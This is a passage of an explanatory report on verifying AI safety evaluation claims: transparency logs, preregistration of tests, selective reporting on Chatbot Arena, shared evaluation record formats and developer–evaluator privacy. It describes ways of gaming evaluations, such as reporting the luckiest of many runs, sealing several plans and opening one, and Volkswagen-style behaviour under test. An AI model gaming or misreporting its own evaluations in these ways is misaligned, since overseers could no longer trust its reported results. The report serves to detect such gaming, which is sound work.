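The log also does not show that the record is complete, because a developer can run a test and never submit it. Even among submitted entries, an ordinary log cannot prove that a search returned every match. A critic who searches for the developer's runs and finds one cannot rule out that the search service hid four others. She has to download every entry or rely on someone who has. transparency.dev suggests adding a *verifiable map*, which would let an operator prove that search results are complete.

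### Certificate Transparency, Rekor and SCITT

Certificate Transparency is the model for most later logs. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it relies on a certificate from a *certificate authority* to confirm the site's key. In 2011 attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates. Engineers at Google responded by designing public logs where website owners could look for certificates they had not requested. The first specification appeared in 2013. The industry has not adopted version 2.0, by Laurie and colleagues, but working logs use essentially the same tree.

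The logs are nearly complete because browsers require certificates to be logged. Chrome and Safari reject a new certificate unless it carries signed promises to record it from at least two logs, or three if it is valid for more than 180 days. An authority that skips the logs sells certificates that do not work in those browsers. AI evaluations have no equivalent gatekeeper, but buyers or regulators could become one by refusing to consider any claim without a log entry.

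Certificate logs also benefit from readers who can recognise a false entry, since the owner of a domain knows which certificates it requested. Anyone can check some other logs. The log of packages for the programming language Go, for example, should never list two different hashes for the same version of a package, and transparency.dev describes a program that downloads every entry to confirm this. Readers of an evaluation log could similarly check whether a developer had logged both "12 of 600" and "60 of 600" for the same run, but they would need the transcripts to find out which count is right.

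Rekor applies the same idea to software. It belongs to Sigstore, a project that followed the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds. A developer signs a program and Rekor records the signature, so the developer can notice if somebody else signs in its name. *Rekor v2 GA*, Sigstore's announcement of a redesigned version, explains that the log no longer stores *attestations* (signed statements about a program). Users must keep those themselves, along with the inclusion proof they receive on submission. An evaluation log built this way would hold a fingerprint of the developer's record, and the developer would have to preserve the record.

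According to the announcement, Sigstore would add witnessing soon. NVIDIA's user guide, *Rekor v2 Signing*, lists witnessing as part of the system.

The most general design is SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), an architecture from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. *RFC 9943*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, defines the architecture, which extends Certificate Transparency to signed statements of any kind. An *issuer*, such as the developer, signs a statement and submits it to a *transparency service*. The service checks the signature and applies its *registration policy*, its rules for what it accepts. It then adds the statement to its log and returns a *receipt*, a signed proof that the statement is in the log. Anyone who knows the service's public key can verify the receipt offline.

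Several features suit evaluation records. A statement may contain only the hash of a file too large or sensitive to submit, such as a set of 600 harmful requests and replies. The service must log its own registration policy, so it cannot secretly change what it accepts. An issuer can log a correction under the same subject, and readers see both versions. The document's stated scope is software, although the format works for other goods. Its list of threats to software includes falsified test results.

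Birkholz and colleagues published the architecture in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the IETF's entry level for standards. It defines a format for signatures and receipts that evaluators can use. The service does not need to interpret a statement's contents, however, so evaluators would still have to agree on what an evaluation statement must contain. Birkholz and colleagues also advise readers to reject any statement that has no receipt from a service they trust.

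### Proposals to log machine-learning models

The work closest to AI evaluation concerns the models themselves. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers sign the models they publish on sites such as Hugging Face and record the signatures in Rekor. Users could then confirm that they have downloaded the same version as everyone else, and developers who monitor the log could spot models that somebody else signed in their name. Meiklejohn and colleagues have released software for this. They also propose that developers commit to their training data in a Merkle-like structure, which would let them later prove whether a particular item was in it.

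Researchers have found more than a hundred instances of malware on Hugging Face, and others found 1,681 leaked access tokens, which could let attackers upload models under someone else's name. Hugging Face already let publishers sign their uploads with keys they managed themselves, but studies found that fewer than 2% of models used the feature. Sigstore may help by removing most of the work of managing keys, but the low uptake still suggests that an optional log of evaluations would attract few entries.

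Meiklejohn and colleagues discuss the objection that such tools are premature and too expensive while the field is changing quickly. They answer that model-sharing sites could adopt signing without changing the software developers use for training. They chose Sigstore over SCITT partly because SCITT was at an early stage, but that reason is weaker now that the IETF has published the SCITT standard.

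A signed model would help in a dispute over which model the developer tested, at least when outsiders can download it.

### Who must be trusted, and what each design costs

A developer that wants to establish when its record existed could instead pay a timestamp authority, write a hash to a public blockchain or keep its own hash-chained file. A *public blockchain* is a log that many independent computers maintain together, using rules called a consensus protocol to agree on the order of entries. The table compares these designs with a public log that has one operator and several witnesses.

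| Design | Who must be honest | Cost | Main weakness in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator with witnesses | Enough witnesses to prevent two conflicting checkpoints | Storage, staff and recruitment of witnesses | Readers must agree on which witnesses count |
| Public blockchain | Whoever controls most of the computing power or money behind the consensus | A fee for each transaction, which can vary widely | Readers must follow the chain or trust a website that does |
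| Timestamp authority | The authority | Very little per stamp | No public list, so nobody can count the runs |
| Private hash-chained file | The file's owner | Milliseconds per record | The owner can rewrite the whole file |

The cost of a public log depends heavily on its size. Aas reports that Let's Encrypt's older logs cost close to seven figures a year in cloud services. Let's Encrypt splits its log into six-month *shards*, each holding 7 to 10 terabytes in a database. An evaluation log would be far smaller. If each entry took 2 kilobytes, a million entries would fill 2 gigabytes, thousands of times less than one shard, and staff would probably cost more than storage.

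Newer designs are also cheaper to run at any size. They divide the tree into *tiles*, which are fixed files of 256 hashes or entries. Readers download the tiles and compute the proofs themselves, so the operator can serve ordinary files instead of running a database. The downloads are somewhat larger. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* estimates about 24 kilobytes for a typical proof in a log of 100 million records, whereas the hashes alone would take less than one kilobyte.

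A private file takes little computing time to produce but gives outsiders little protection. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a prototype that records decisions by an AI system's policy filter and groups them into signed Merkle trees. Building and signing a tree of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds on an Apple M4 Pro computer. The owner could presumably replace those records with false ones and rebuild the tree just as fast. Beshane acknowledges that without an outside witness, whoever holds the signing key can maintain two histories or leave records out.

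Tests of the prototype also measured how much protecting records from a crash slows the log. When the system confirmed each record before safely storing it, the median delay was 0.14 milliseconds, but a power failure could erase a confirmed record. When the system waited for storage, the median delay rose to 16 milliseconds, and capacity fell from about 27,000 records a second to about 242. These figures come from a single author's tests on one machine. Even at the slower rate, safely storing 600 transcripts as they arrive would take about two and a half seconds in total, so an evaluator has little reason to choose the riskier setting.

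These designs can be combined. A developer could keep its transcripts in a private chain and submit the latest hash to a public log every hour, leaving it at most an hour to rewrite an entry unnoticed. The operator of a public log could write its root to a blockchain once a day and pay a single fee, however many entries the log had received. Sigstore has separated logging from timestamping. Its log, Rekor, no longer signs timestamps, so users get them from a dedicated timestamp authority instead of relying on the log's clock.

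### How logs fail in operation

The failures of certificate logs show what can go wrong with an evaluation log. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which ended the log's operation. In six cases the operator never added an entry it had promised to include, and in five it added entries too late. Another five were outages of several days. In four cases the log issued inconsistent checkpoints. The remaining three were a loss of data, a corrupted entry and a stolen signing key.

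Ayer, who has for years run a service that monitors these logs, traces only one of the 23 failures to a security breach. Ayer says the checks were meant to catch malicious operators but have mostly caught "innocent operational mistakes". Some of these mistakes look exactly like attacks. In 2016 an operator reused a log's signing key for a test log and so signed contradictory checkpoints, as would happen in a split view. A critic could cite such an accident on an evaluation log to cast doubt on every entry, including true ones. Ayer estimates that better software practices, such as storing a new checkpoint before confirming any submission, would have prevented 12 to 18 of the failures.

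A corrupted log can be impossible to repair. In June 2021 a single bit flipped in Yeti2022, a log run by the company DigiCert, and changed the stored hash of one of its more than 65 million entries. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) explains that a repair would have required finding an entry that produced the damaged hash, which is infeasible. Google retired the log three weeks later, although it found no evidence that DigiCert was at fault. Google later retired three more Yeti logs, two after unrecoverable database failures (DeBlasio, 2022, *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*) and one after unrecoverable errors (Ibarra Lopez, 2025, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*).

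Web users noticed none of this in 2021, according to *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021). Certificates carry promises from several logs, and Chrome kept counting earlier promises from Yeti2022 if the certificate also had one from a working log. The developer could protect itself in the same way by submitting its record to two logs with different operators. SCITT explicitly allows this, and one statement can carry several receipts.

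A stolen signing key is more damaging, because the thief can sign false checkpoints. Birkholz and colleagues describe a remedy in which the service rolls its log back to a point before the theft and issues new receipts under a new key. If the developer logged its record after that point, the rollback removes it, and the developer has to log it again with a later date, which may look suspicious. A receipt from a second log would preserve the original date. Witnesses also limit the damage, because the thief doesn't have their keys. If the operator loses its key, old checkpoints remain valid, but the operator can't sign new ones and has to open a new log.

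Operators also close logs on purpose. Let's Encrypt planned to stop adding entries to its older logs on 30 November 2025 and to shut them down three months later. Sigstore plans to open a new Rekor log periodically and freeze the previous one. Laurie and colleagues recommend that a closing operator publish a final checkpoint, so that any entries added later can be detected. They also recommend keeping the log online until all its certificates have expired or appear in other logs. Evaluation results have no expiry date, and a court might ask in 2036 what a developer knew about its model in 2026, long after the operator had any commercial reason to keep the log running.

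The developer should therefore keep everything a future reader would need to check the record offline: the record itself, the inclusion proof, the checkpoint with its countersignatures, and the public keys of the operator and witnesses. These would fit in a few kilobytes. The reader would also need independent evidence that the keys belonged to those organisations, such as copies in a public archive.

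The cryptography can also weaken over ten years. SHA-1 was a reasonable hash function in 1995, but by 2017 researchers had found a practical way to produce two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. If SHA-256 shows signs of the same weakness, the developer can hash the record and its receipt with a stronger function and log the new hash before forgery becomes practical. The new entry would show that the old receipt existed before anyone could have forged it.

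## Fixing the test and counting the runs before results are known

A log that preserves every entry can still mislead readers if the developer chooses which runs to enter. Suppose the developer tests its model on 600 harmful requests in each of ten configurations, which differ slightly in their standing instructions. The differences have no effect, so the model's true compliance rate is 2% in all ten, but the measured rates still vary by chance. The standard error of each measured rate is √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 600), or about 0.57 percentage points. The lowest of ten independent results is on average about 1.54 standard errors below the true rate. The developer can therefore expect the lowest measured rate to be about 1.1%, or about 7 compliances instead of 12.

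If a developer runs the test several times and logs only the run with the fewest compliances, say 7 in 600, the transcripts are genuine and every hash matches, but readers will mistake a lucky result for a typical one. The error matters most near a threshold. If a buyer accepts at most 9 compliances in 600, a model with a true compliance rate of 2% has about a 24% chance of passing in a single run and about a 94% chance of passing at least once in ten runs.

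Such *selective reporting* does not require intent to deceive. Staff who adjust a model's instructions and keep the best version may think of the last result as simply the result. The bias grows slowly with the number of runs. The lowest count would average about 10 for two runs and about 5 for fifty.

These figures assume that the ten results vary independently. If the same few requests draw a harmful reply every time, the results will differ less and the developer will gain less by choosing among them. Real configurations also differ in quality, so the lowest count may partly reflect a safer one. That part of the improvement is real if the developer releases that configuration. Publishing all ten runs would solve the problem and give readers a better estimate than any single run.

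### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The clearest evidence of selective reporting in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which developers want high scores. Visitors type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called Bradley–Terry converts the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their direct comparisons.

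In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million comparisons. They found that some developers had tested many unreleased variants under anonymous labels and could then publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested ten, and no academic laboratory tested any. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

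Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of the private variants, so they could not measure what Meta gained. They estimated the possible gain by simulation, giving about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another, figures that are hard to reconcile. They also submitted one model twice under different labels. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

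Arena, which operates the leaderboard, replied that the 100-point figure came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would mean winning about 52% of comparisons instead of 50%. It added that any developer may test variants, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error.

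The overlap shows that the 17-point gap could easily be chance, but a developer that picks the higher score still benefits from it. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11, so the best of 27 identical models would score roughly 20 points too high. Arena's lower figure is plausible for models with more votes. A gain of 100 points would require variants that differ in quality, so part of it would be deserved.

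Arena first responded that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this did not address the main complaint, that developers could test dozens of models and leave the other scores unpublished. The September 2025 policy of Arena, then called LMArena, still lets developers test multiple private variants and sends the results only to them (LMArena, 2025). If a developer later releases a tested model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

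New votes correct the score because they are a second test, and nobody chose the model for its luck in that test. Likewise, if a developer published the luckiest of ten refusal tests, its model would still average 12 compliances on 600 fresh requests. But Arena's visitors supply new votes for free, while someone has to write 600 new requests and grade the responses. New votes also don't remove the advantage developers get from collecting visitors' prompts in private tests, since training on those prompts may make a model better at pleasing those visitors.

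Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. In the refusal test, a limit of three runs in total would raise the expected best count from 7 to about 9, reducing the bias but not removing it.

### Preregistration by commitment

*Preregistration* means fixing a test's plan before seeing its results. Each part of the plan removes a choice that the developer could otherwise make after learning which option looked best.

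| Part of the plan | In the example | Choice it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | Hash of the 600 requests | Dropping requests that drew harmful replies |
| Model and settings | Exact version, safeguards on, one attempt per request | Reporting the most flattering configuration |
| Harness and grader | Hash of the code and of the grader's instructions | Regrading until the count falls |
| Blank replies | Repeat once, then count as refusals | Setting the rule after seeing its effect |
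| Criterion | Fewer than 3% compliances | Moving the threshold |
| Number of runs | One | Stopping after a lucky run |

Carro, Burnell and colleagues have written PREP-Eval, a protocol for preregistering AI evaluations. Evaluators who follow it also describe how uncertain their estimates will be and which problems might disrupt the test. NIST's January 2026 draft on benchmark evaluations starts with defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, then covers running tests and reporting results. NIST intends these practices to be voluntary. Cüneyt Öztürk, whose company makes preregistration software, says in a funding appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund that the draft explicitly compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration.

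A developer that doesn't want rivals or the tested model's trainers to see the plan early can publish a commitment instead. The commitment includes a random string, or *salt*. Without it, someone trying to guess the plan could check every combination of 50 public benchmarks, 10 metrics and 100 thresholds on an ordinary laptop in about a second. If the developer loses the salt, nobody can open the commitment, and even an honest developer would appear to be hiding a result.

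The format must also mark where the plan ends and the salt begins, for example by fixing the salt's length. Otherwise "threshold 1" followed by a salt beginning "5a9" could produce the same hash as "threshold 15" followed by a salt beginning "a9", and the developer could choose between the two thresholds after the test.

The developer timestamps and logs the hash before the run, and reveals the plan and the salt afterwards. A reader can check them against the log entry, then compare the plan with what the developer did. For example, she can confirm that the published requests match the hash in the plan and that the developer treated blank replies as described in the plan.

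She still can't tell whether the run came after the commitment. The developer could have run the test on Monday, committed on Tuesday to a threshold it knew the model would meet, and published on Wednesday. One defence is to select the questions at random after the commitment. The developer commits to a pool of 6,000 requests, and the next output of a *randomness beacon*, a public service that issues unpredictable numbers on a schedule, determines which 600 are used. A developer could still test all 6,000 in advance, but it could not choose which 600 would count. The drawback is that somebody has to write ten times as many requests.

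Honest evaluators sometimes need to change a plan, for instance when they find that the grader misreads one type of reply. They can log an amendment so that readers can compare both versions. Öztürk did something similar with the goals in his funding appeal. He had promised to judge the project on 1 December 2026 by whether other software adopted it. He later moved the date to 1 February 2027, widened the criteria and posted a correction explaining both changes. A critic could still use such openness unfairly, since a plan with three documented amendments may look worse than one that was never published.

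### PRML, a small working protocol

With Öztürk's format, PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest), a developer can carry out most of this procedure using a few commands in a free program called falsify. The developer writes a short file, the *manifest*, with nine fields: the format's version, an identifier for the claim, the date, the metric, a comparator such as "less than", the threshold, the dataset with its hash, the random seed and the producer's name. The sample manifest in *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML*, an article about the format, does not name the tested model. The example in falsify's *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs* shows that an adapter for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, does record the model's version.

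The "lock" command rewrites the manifest in a standard form and hashes it. Otherwise, two files with the same plan but different spacing would have different hashes, and an honest developer could seem to have changed its criteria. The "anchor" command sends the manifest to a public registry, which obtains a timestamp from an independent authority and an entry in Rekor. A "sealed" option publishes only the hash and the timestamps. After the test, the "verify" command compares the result with the threshold and returns PASS, FAIL or TAMPERED. In the program's demonstration, someone lowers a threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 after locking it. The command returns TAMPERED, even though the result of 0.934 would have passed under either threshold.

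For the refusal test, the developer would lock "compliance rate less than 0.03", run the 600 requests and enter 0.02, and the program would return PASS. It would also return PASS if the model had complied with 60 requests and the developer still entered 0.02, because it accepts whatever result the user types. Öztürk acknowledges this in the documentation and adds that a receipt does not show that the run happened after the timestamp or that the threshold was the right one. In his file type registration with IANA (2026), the body that keeps lists of standard internet identifiers, he also warns that PRML does not stop a producer from publishing only favourable outcomes.

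A preregistered test can at least make failures visible. In October 2026, falsify's documentation listed a test of SynthID-Text, a watermark for AI-written text, whose criteria had been timestamped before the main run. Eight of the twelve outcomes met the criteria and four did not. A reader who saw only the eight successes would have thought better of the watermark.

PRML is at an early stage. Öztürk wrote all four versions of the software himself, in different programming languages, so their agreement is weak evidence that the design is sound. In a second appeal, *Independent cryptographic review of PRML*, he seeks $6,000 for an outside security review. The reviewer would check, among other things, whether a sealed commitment could be opened as a different set of criteria. Tying a commitment to evidence from the run itself is also an open problem. Later releases include commands for this,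 but the receipts still do not prove when the run took place.

Öztürk describes adoption of the format as "close to zero", and an attempt to recruit three outside contributors within two weeks brought in none. He also reports an objection from an assurance firm that its managed assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. Such a plan may satisfy the firm and its client, but unless they had logged a hash of it, an outsider would have to trust them about when they wrote it.

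To show that the problem is real, Öztürk read 29 case studies from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government programme in which, according to the OECD, each round of testing ends in a published case study or report. He concluded that only three let a reader recover the rule separating a good result from a bad one. Öztürk made this count alone and has a product to promote, but he has published his verdict on each document so that others can dispute it. Some testers in the other 26 may also have fixed a rule in advance without publishing it. Öztürk also reports that *Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), found no preregistration recorded for any of 635 benchmarks, though the paper leaves commitments made before a run to separate systems.

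### Committing to many plans and revealing one

A developer can cheat even with a perfect commitment scheme by logging ten sealed plans, one for each configuration, running all ten tests and opening only the plan that produced 7 compliances. That plan's timestamp precedes the run, its hash matches and the developer followed it exactly.

The developer can cheat with even less effort by running the test only once. Before the test, it logs five sealed plans that differ only in the threshold: 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3%. If the model then complies with 8 requests, or 1.3%, the developer opens the plan with the 1.5% threshold and appears to have met a demanding target that it set in advance. Readers of the log can't tell from the other four hashes what those plans contain.

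A public count of commitments would expose both tricks. Each commitment would carry the developer's verified name and a label for the model and test, so a critic could see ten plans and only one result. The count is useful even if the other nine plans stay sealed. A reader who knows that 7 was the lowest of ten results can work out that this minimum is typical for a model with a true rate of 2%, and so should not take it as evidence of a lower rate. Öztürk suggests numbering claims in sequence so that omissions leave gaps. His ideas for a future version include a field called "leaves_total", also aimed at selective disclosure.

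Keeping such a count takes very little computing, but the log's operator needs staff to check identities, because otherwise a developer could register its spare plans under another company's name. Competitors would also learn how often the developer tests and when. An honest developer that abandoned six runs because of software faults would have to explain six unopened plans, and a hostile critic might not accept the explanation.

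A *mandatory reveal date* puts pressure on the developer to open every plan. For example, any plan still sealed after 90 days might count as a failed test. Somebody with influence over the developer, such as a large buyer or a regulator, would have to enforce the rule. The main drawback is that opening a plan may require publishing the test requests. Future models could then train on them, and the developer would have to write a new test set. Early disclosure could also reveal an unreleased product.

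An outside evaluator could instead register the plan and run the test, which would add the evaluator's fee and the work of giving it access to the model. The developer would then need the evaluator's help to hide a bad result, but an evaluator that hopes for repeat business may agree to stay silent. The developer could also hire three evaluators and cite only one. Arena ran every private test on its own platform, yet its rules kept the unsuccessful variants off the leaderboard. An independent evaluator therefore helps only if it must publish at least the number of tests it ran.

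None of these remedies detects a run that nobody registered. The organisation that hosts the model could detect some unregistered runs by numbering every evaluation run and including the number in the signed result. A reader who saw "run 10" would know to ask about the nine earlier runs. The host would have to build this system and distinguish tests from ordinary use. A developer could hide a run by mixing its 600 requests with customer traffic. Large developers often host their own models, so they would be numbering their own runs.

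If the developer registers every run but cannot publish them all, it can publish one chosen at random. nocherry's *Commit-Reveal Protocol Specification*, an undated draft, describes a system in which a randomness beacon selects the items to reveal after someone has committed to all of them. If the beacon selected one of ten equivalent runs, the published result would average 12 compliances, with no bias towards the lowest. The developer would have to accept that the beacon might pick its unluckiest run, which might show 17 or 18.

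A sceptic who trusts none of these counts can pay for a new test on 600 fresh requests of the same kind. The new test would probably correct the estimate, but it would rarely prove that the developer hid earlier runs, because even when nothing is hidden, one run can easily produce 7 compliances and another 12.

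## What a log entry contains and what it can withhold

When two tests of the same model disagree, a critic can look for the cause only if she knows how the testers ran each one. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA 65B scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, when testers used different harnesses. A log that stored only the two scores would not have helped anyone resolve the disagreement.

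### The fields a critic needs

The table lists what a stranger needs in order to dispute the claim that a model complied with 12 of 600 harmful requests.

| Field | What the developer records | Dispute that stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact version, provider, randomness setting, safeguards on or off | Whether customers get the model that took the test |
| Harness version | Hash of the test software | Whether a gap between two scores comes from the model or the software |
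| Prompts | The 600 requests and any standing instructions | Whether the requests were easy to refuse |
| Tools | Any web search or code execution the model could use | Whether the model would do more harm with the tools customers give it |
| Token budget | Limit on reasoning and reply length, in tokens (fragments of words) | Whether replies stopped before the harmful part |
| Outputs for each item | All 600 replies and any errors | Whether only 12 replies were harmful |
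| Grader and its decisions | The grader's version and instructions, and 600 verdicts | Whether the grader was lenient or someone miscounted |
| Exclusions | Every request dropped or repeated, with the reason | Whether the developer really started with 600 requests |
| Who ran the test | The developer, an outside evaluator or both | Whose word the claim depends on |
| Who paid | The funder, and any right to block publication | Whether the evaluator had a reason to please the developer |

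The outputs for each item often explain a surprising score. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks and compared the score for each item with the HELM project's published records, which revealed causes of disagreement that average scores would have hidden. On one benchmark, the published replies from a model called Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced text that scored low but above zero. On another, the two runs used different questions because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows.

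If a log entry omits the harness, a critic cannot apply a standard correction for it. On one agent benchmark, Batzner and colleagues found that switching from one harness to another substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another.

### Every Eval Ever, a shared format

Batzner and colleagues' remedy is a common file format and a public collection of results. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, launched the project in February 2026, according to its *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. Each run has a file that records who produced the result, which model they tested, the settings they used, and how to read the score. An optional second file has one line per test item, with the prompt, reply, score, tokens used and any error. By May 2026 the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks,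 with results converted from 31 formats. OpenEval, a similar repository, is organised by test item instead of by run.

The format includes most of the fields in the table, such as the grader's instructions and whether the developer or a third party ran the test, but it has no dedicated field for who paid. Many fields are optional because a stricter format would have excluded many existing results. Converting results to the format can also hide which items were excluded. One converter enters a zero when an item has no numerical score, so a reader may need the raw data to tell a missing grade from a wrong answer.

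The summary file can include a hash of the item file, which would expose a later change to any reply. The format accepts MD5 hashes, but anyone can now make two different files with the same MD5 hash, so an evaluator who expects a dispute is better off with SHA-256, which the format also accepts. The project's rules forbid changes to an accepted record, so a correction goes into a new record and the old one stays with a pointer to its replacement. Readers depend on the maintainers to follow these rules, but a developer can get stronger protection by also entering the record's hash in a public log.

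### What evaluators fill in

Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards to combine these records with descriptions of benchmarks and models. They based the fields on a review of 52 papers and refined the website through interviews with evaluators and policy staff. The cards place each score in a hierarchy of up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite such as a leaderboard, a single benchmark, a part of that benchmark, and a metric. A reader who sees "0.994 on MATH" can find out which of several tests called MATH produced it.

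The EvalEval Coalition's website, *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, shows four signals on each card: whether the record has the settings needed to repeat the test, how fully the benchmark is documented, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources or set-ups disagree. A summary mode explains these signals in plain language, and a research mode lists the missing fields. The website treats a missing field as "a claim not made" and never estimates its contents.

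In June 2026 the cards covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Reuel and colleagues checked 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The limit on reply length was missing from 95.6% and the randomness setting from 93.9%. In records of agent tests, the fields for the agent's plan and its limits were always empty. In 180 cases, a developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. Outsiders filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and developers filled in none.

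Sources often disagree when they report the same measurement. In 94 of 181 such groups, the scores differed by more than the cards' 5% threshold. For example, reported scores for GPT-5 on one mathematics benchmark ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. But only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had more than one source, so most scores can't be compared with another source's.

The cards record no preregistered plan for any benchmark, but this does not show that nobody preregistered, because the fields the cards import from other databases do not include one for preregistration.

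Some of the other gaps may also come from how the databases were filled. The median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation fields filled, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description to import. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% for completeness and the rest 11%, so the low median mainly reflects missing descriptions. Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of their results did not identify the platform that served the model. The figure fell to 73% when they gave each of the 31 source formats equal weight, which suggests that a few large imports dominate the total. The import may also have missed settings that evaluators published in an appendix.

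A reader who relies on these records can still repeat almost none of the tests. Even a full record would not guarantee a good test. Reuel and colleagues warn of *safetywashing*, in which developers present complete documentation as evidence of a rigorous evaluation.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written for the AAIMES Network (also known as NAAIMES), Canada's AI safety institute addresses the question of money by asking evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer and any conflict of interest. It also asks them to explain the test's purpose and method, the model's settings, and the uncertainty and limits of the result. The institute recommends as much openness as possible by default, but lists several things to withhold.

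### Why full publication can do harm

Publishing all 600 transcripts would give readers twelve requests that get past the model's safeguards, along with the harmful replies. The AAIMES Network warns that publishing such tests in full amounts to giving attackers an instruction manual. In tests about weapons or cyberattacks, the questions themselves may contain dangerous information. The network suggests describing how evaluators built and checked such a test set, perhaps with invented examples, instead of releasing it.

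Transcripts may also include personal data, for instance if the developer took some requests from customers' conversations. Privacy law can require the developer to erase such data, but an append-only log is designed to prevent erasure. The developer should therefore log only a salted hash and keep the transcript elsewhere. If it later destroys the transcript and the salt, the hash reveals practically nothing, but critics can no longer check that item.

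Trade secrets are a third reason to withhold material, since a description of the model's filters could help competitors and attackers. Finally, developers may train later models on published test items, deliberately or not, and so spoil the test. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites a check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems from the site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones, probably because it had memorised the older answers.

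### Public and private benchmarks

If evaluators keep test items secret to prevent this, readers have to trust them about what the test contains. Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's *content*, such as its questions and answers, private while publishing its *design*, which covers what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. The SAT, an American university admissions test, works roughly this way. Its owner keeps live questions confidential but publishes test specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

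Existing AI benchmarks differ in how much they publish. HELM publishes nearly all its prompts and replies, so anyone can audit it, but developers can also train on them. Its medical version withholds some items to protect patients. SEAL, a set of leaderboards from Scale AI, keeps its questions secret. Scale also supplies training data to AI developers, and Truong and colleagues warn that overlap between this data and its tests could give its clients an advantage. Outsiders cannot check for overlap without seeing the questions.

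AI tests are harder to keep secret than exams. A student remembers only part of an exam, but when a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives every question in full and can store them all. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend replacing hidden questions regularly. The AAIMES Network suggests publishing part of a test set and comparing scores on the public and hidden parts. A much higher score on the public part may mean the model was trained on it. The network considers the right proportion to publish unsettled, but expects evaluators would have to withhold most of the items.

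Truong and colleagues describe two opposing views. Supporters of full openness would replace spoiled questions instead of hiding them, because any secret favours people with inside access. Supporters of full secrecy think an uncontaminated score matters more than letting others reproduce it. The compromise can also make a result hard to dispute, because Truong and colleagues count the rules for marking and adding up answers as content to hide, even though they call for public scoring criteria. If the developer hid the rule for what counts as compliance, a critic could not challenge the figure of 12 even if she had all 600 replies. The developer should publish that rule, or at least commit to it before the test and reveal it afterwards.

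### Mutual privacy between developer and evaluator

An outside evaluator has secrets to protect as well. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines the conflict using sets. P_D is what the developer wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the developer. If these sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. P_E is what the evaluator wants to hide from the developer, and R_D is what the developer needs from the evaluator. If these sets also overlap, there is a *mutual privacy problem*.

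In the refusal test, the evaluator needs to know exactly which version of the model it is testing, and may want a version without safeguards for comparison. The developer may consider both sensitive. The developer also wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits. Watching the queries is the obvious way to check, but it would reveal the 600 requests.

Outside evaluators usually reach models through the developer's own servers, which favours the developer. Some developers promise certain customers not to retain their data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify such a promise. For this reason, the ARC-AGI benchmark's creators tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of problems and withheld their fully private set. Evaluators also have little bargaining power, because a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse to take part.

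Bucknall and colleagues argue that a developer that knows the method in detail could also improve its score without making the model safer. They compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars ran their emission controls properly only when software detected an official test. An AI developer would usually not need to detect the test, because it controls the model and knows when evaluators are at work.

Some of the conflict is easy to avoid. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version of a model an arbitrary identifier, such as "7f3a", which shows whether two tests used the same version but reveals nothing about how the model works. The developer could still log a false identifier unless something ties the identifier to the model. A neutral intermediary could hold both sides' secrets and report only the result, but both sides would have to trust the intermediary. Sealed hardware might eventually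 reduce the need for that trust.

### Opening 50 of the 600 items

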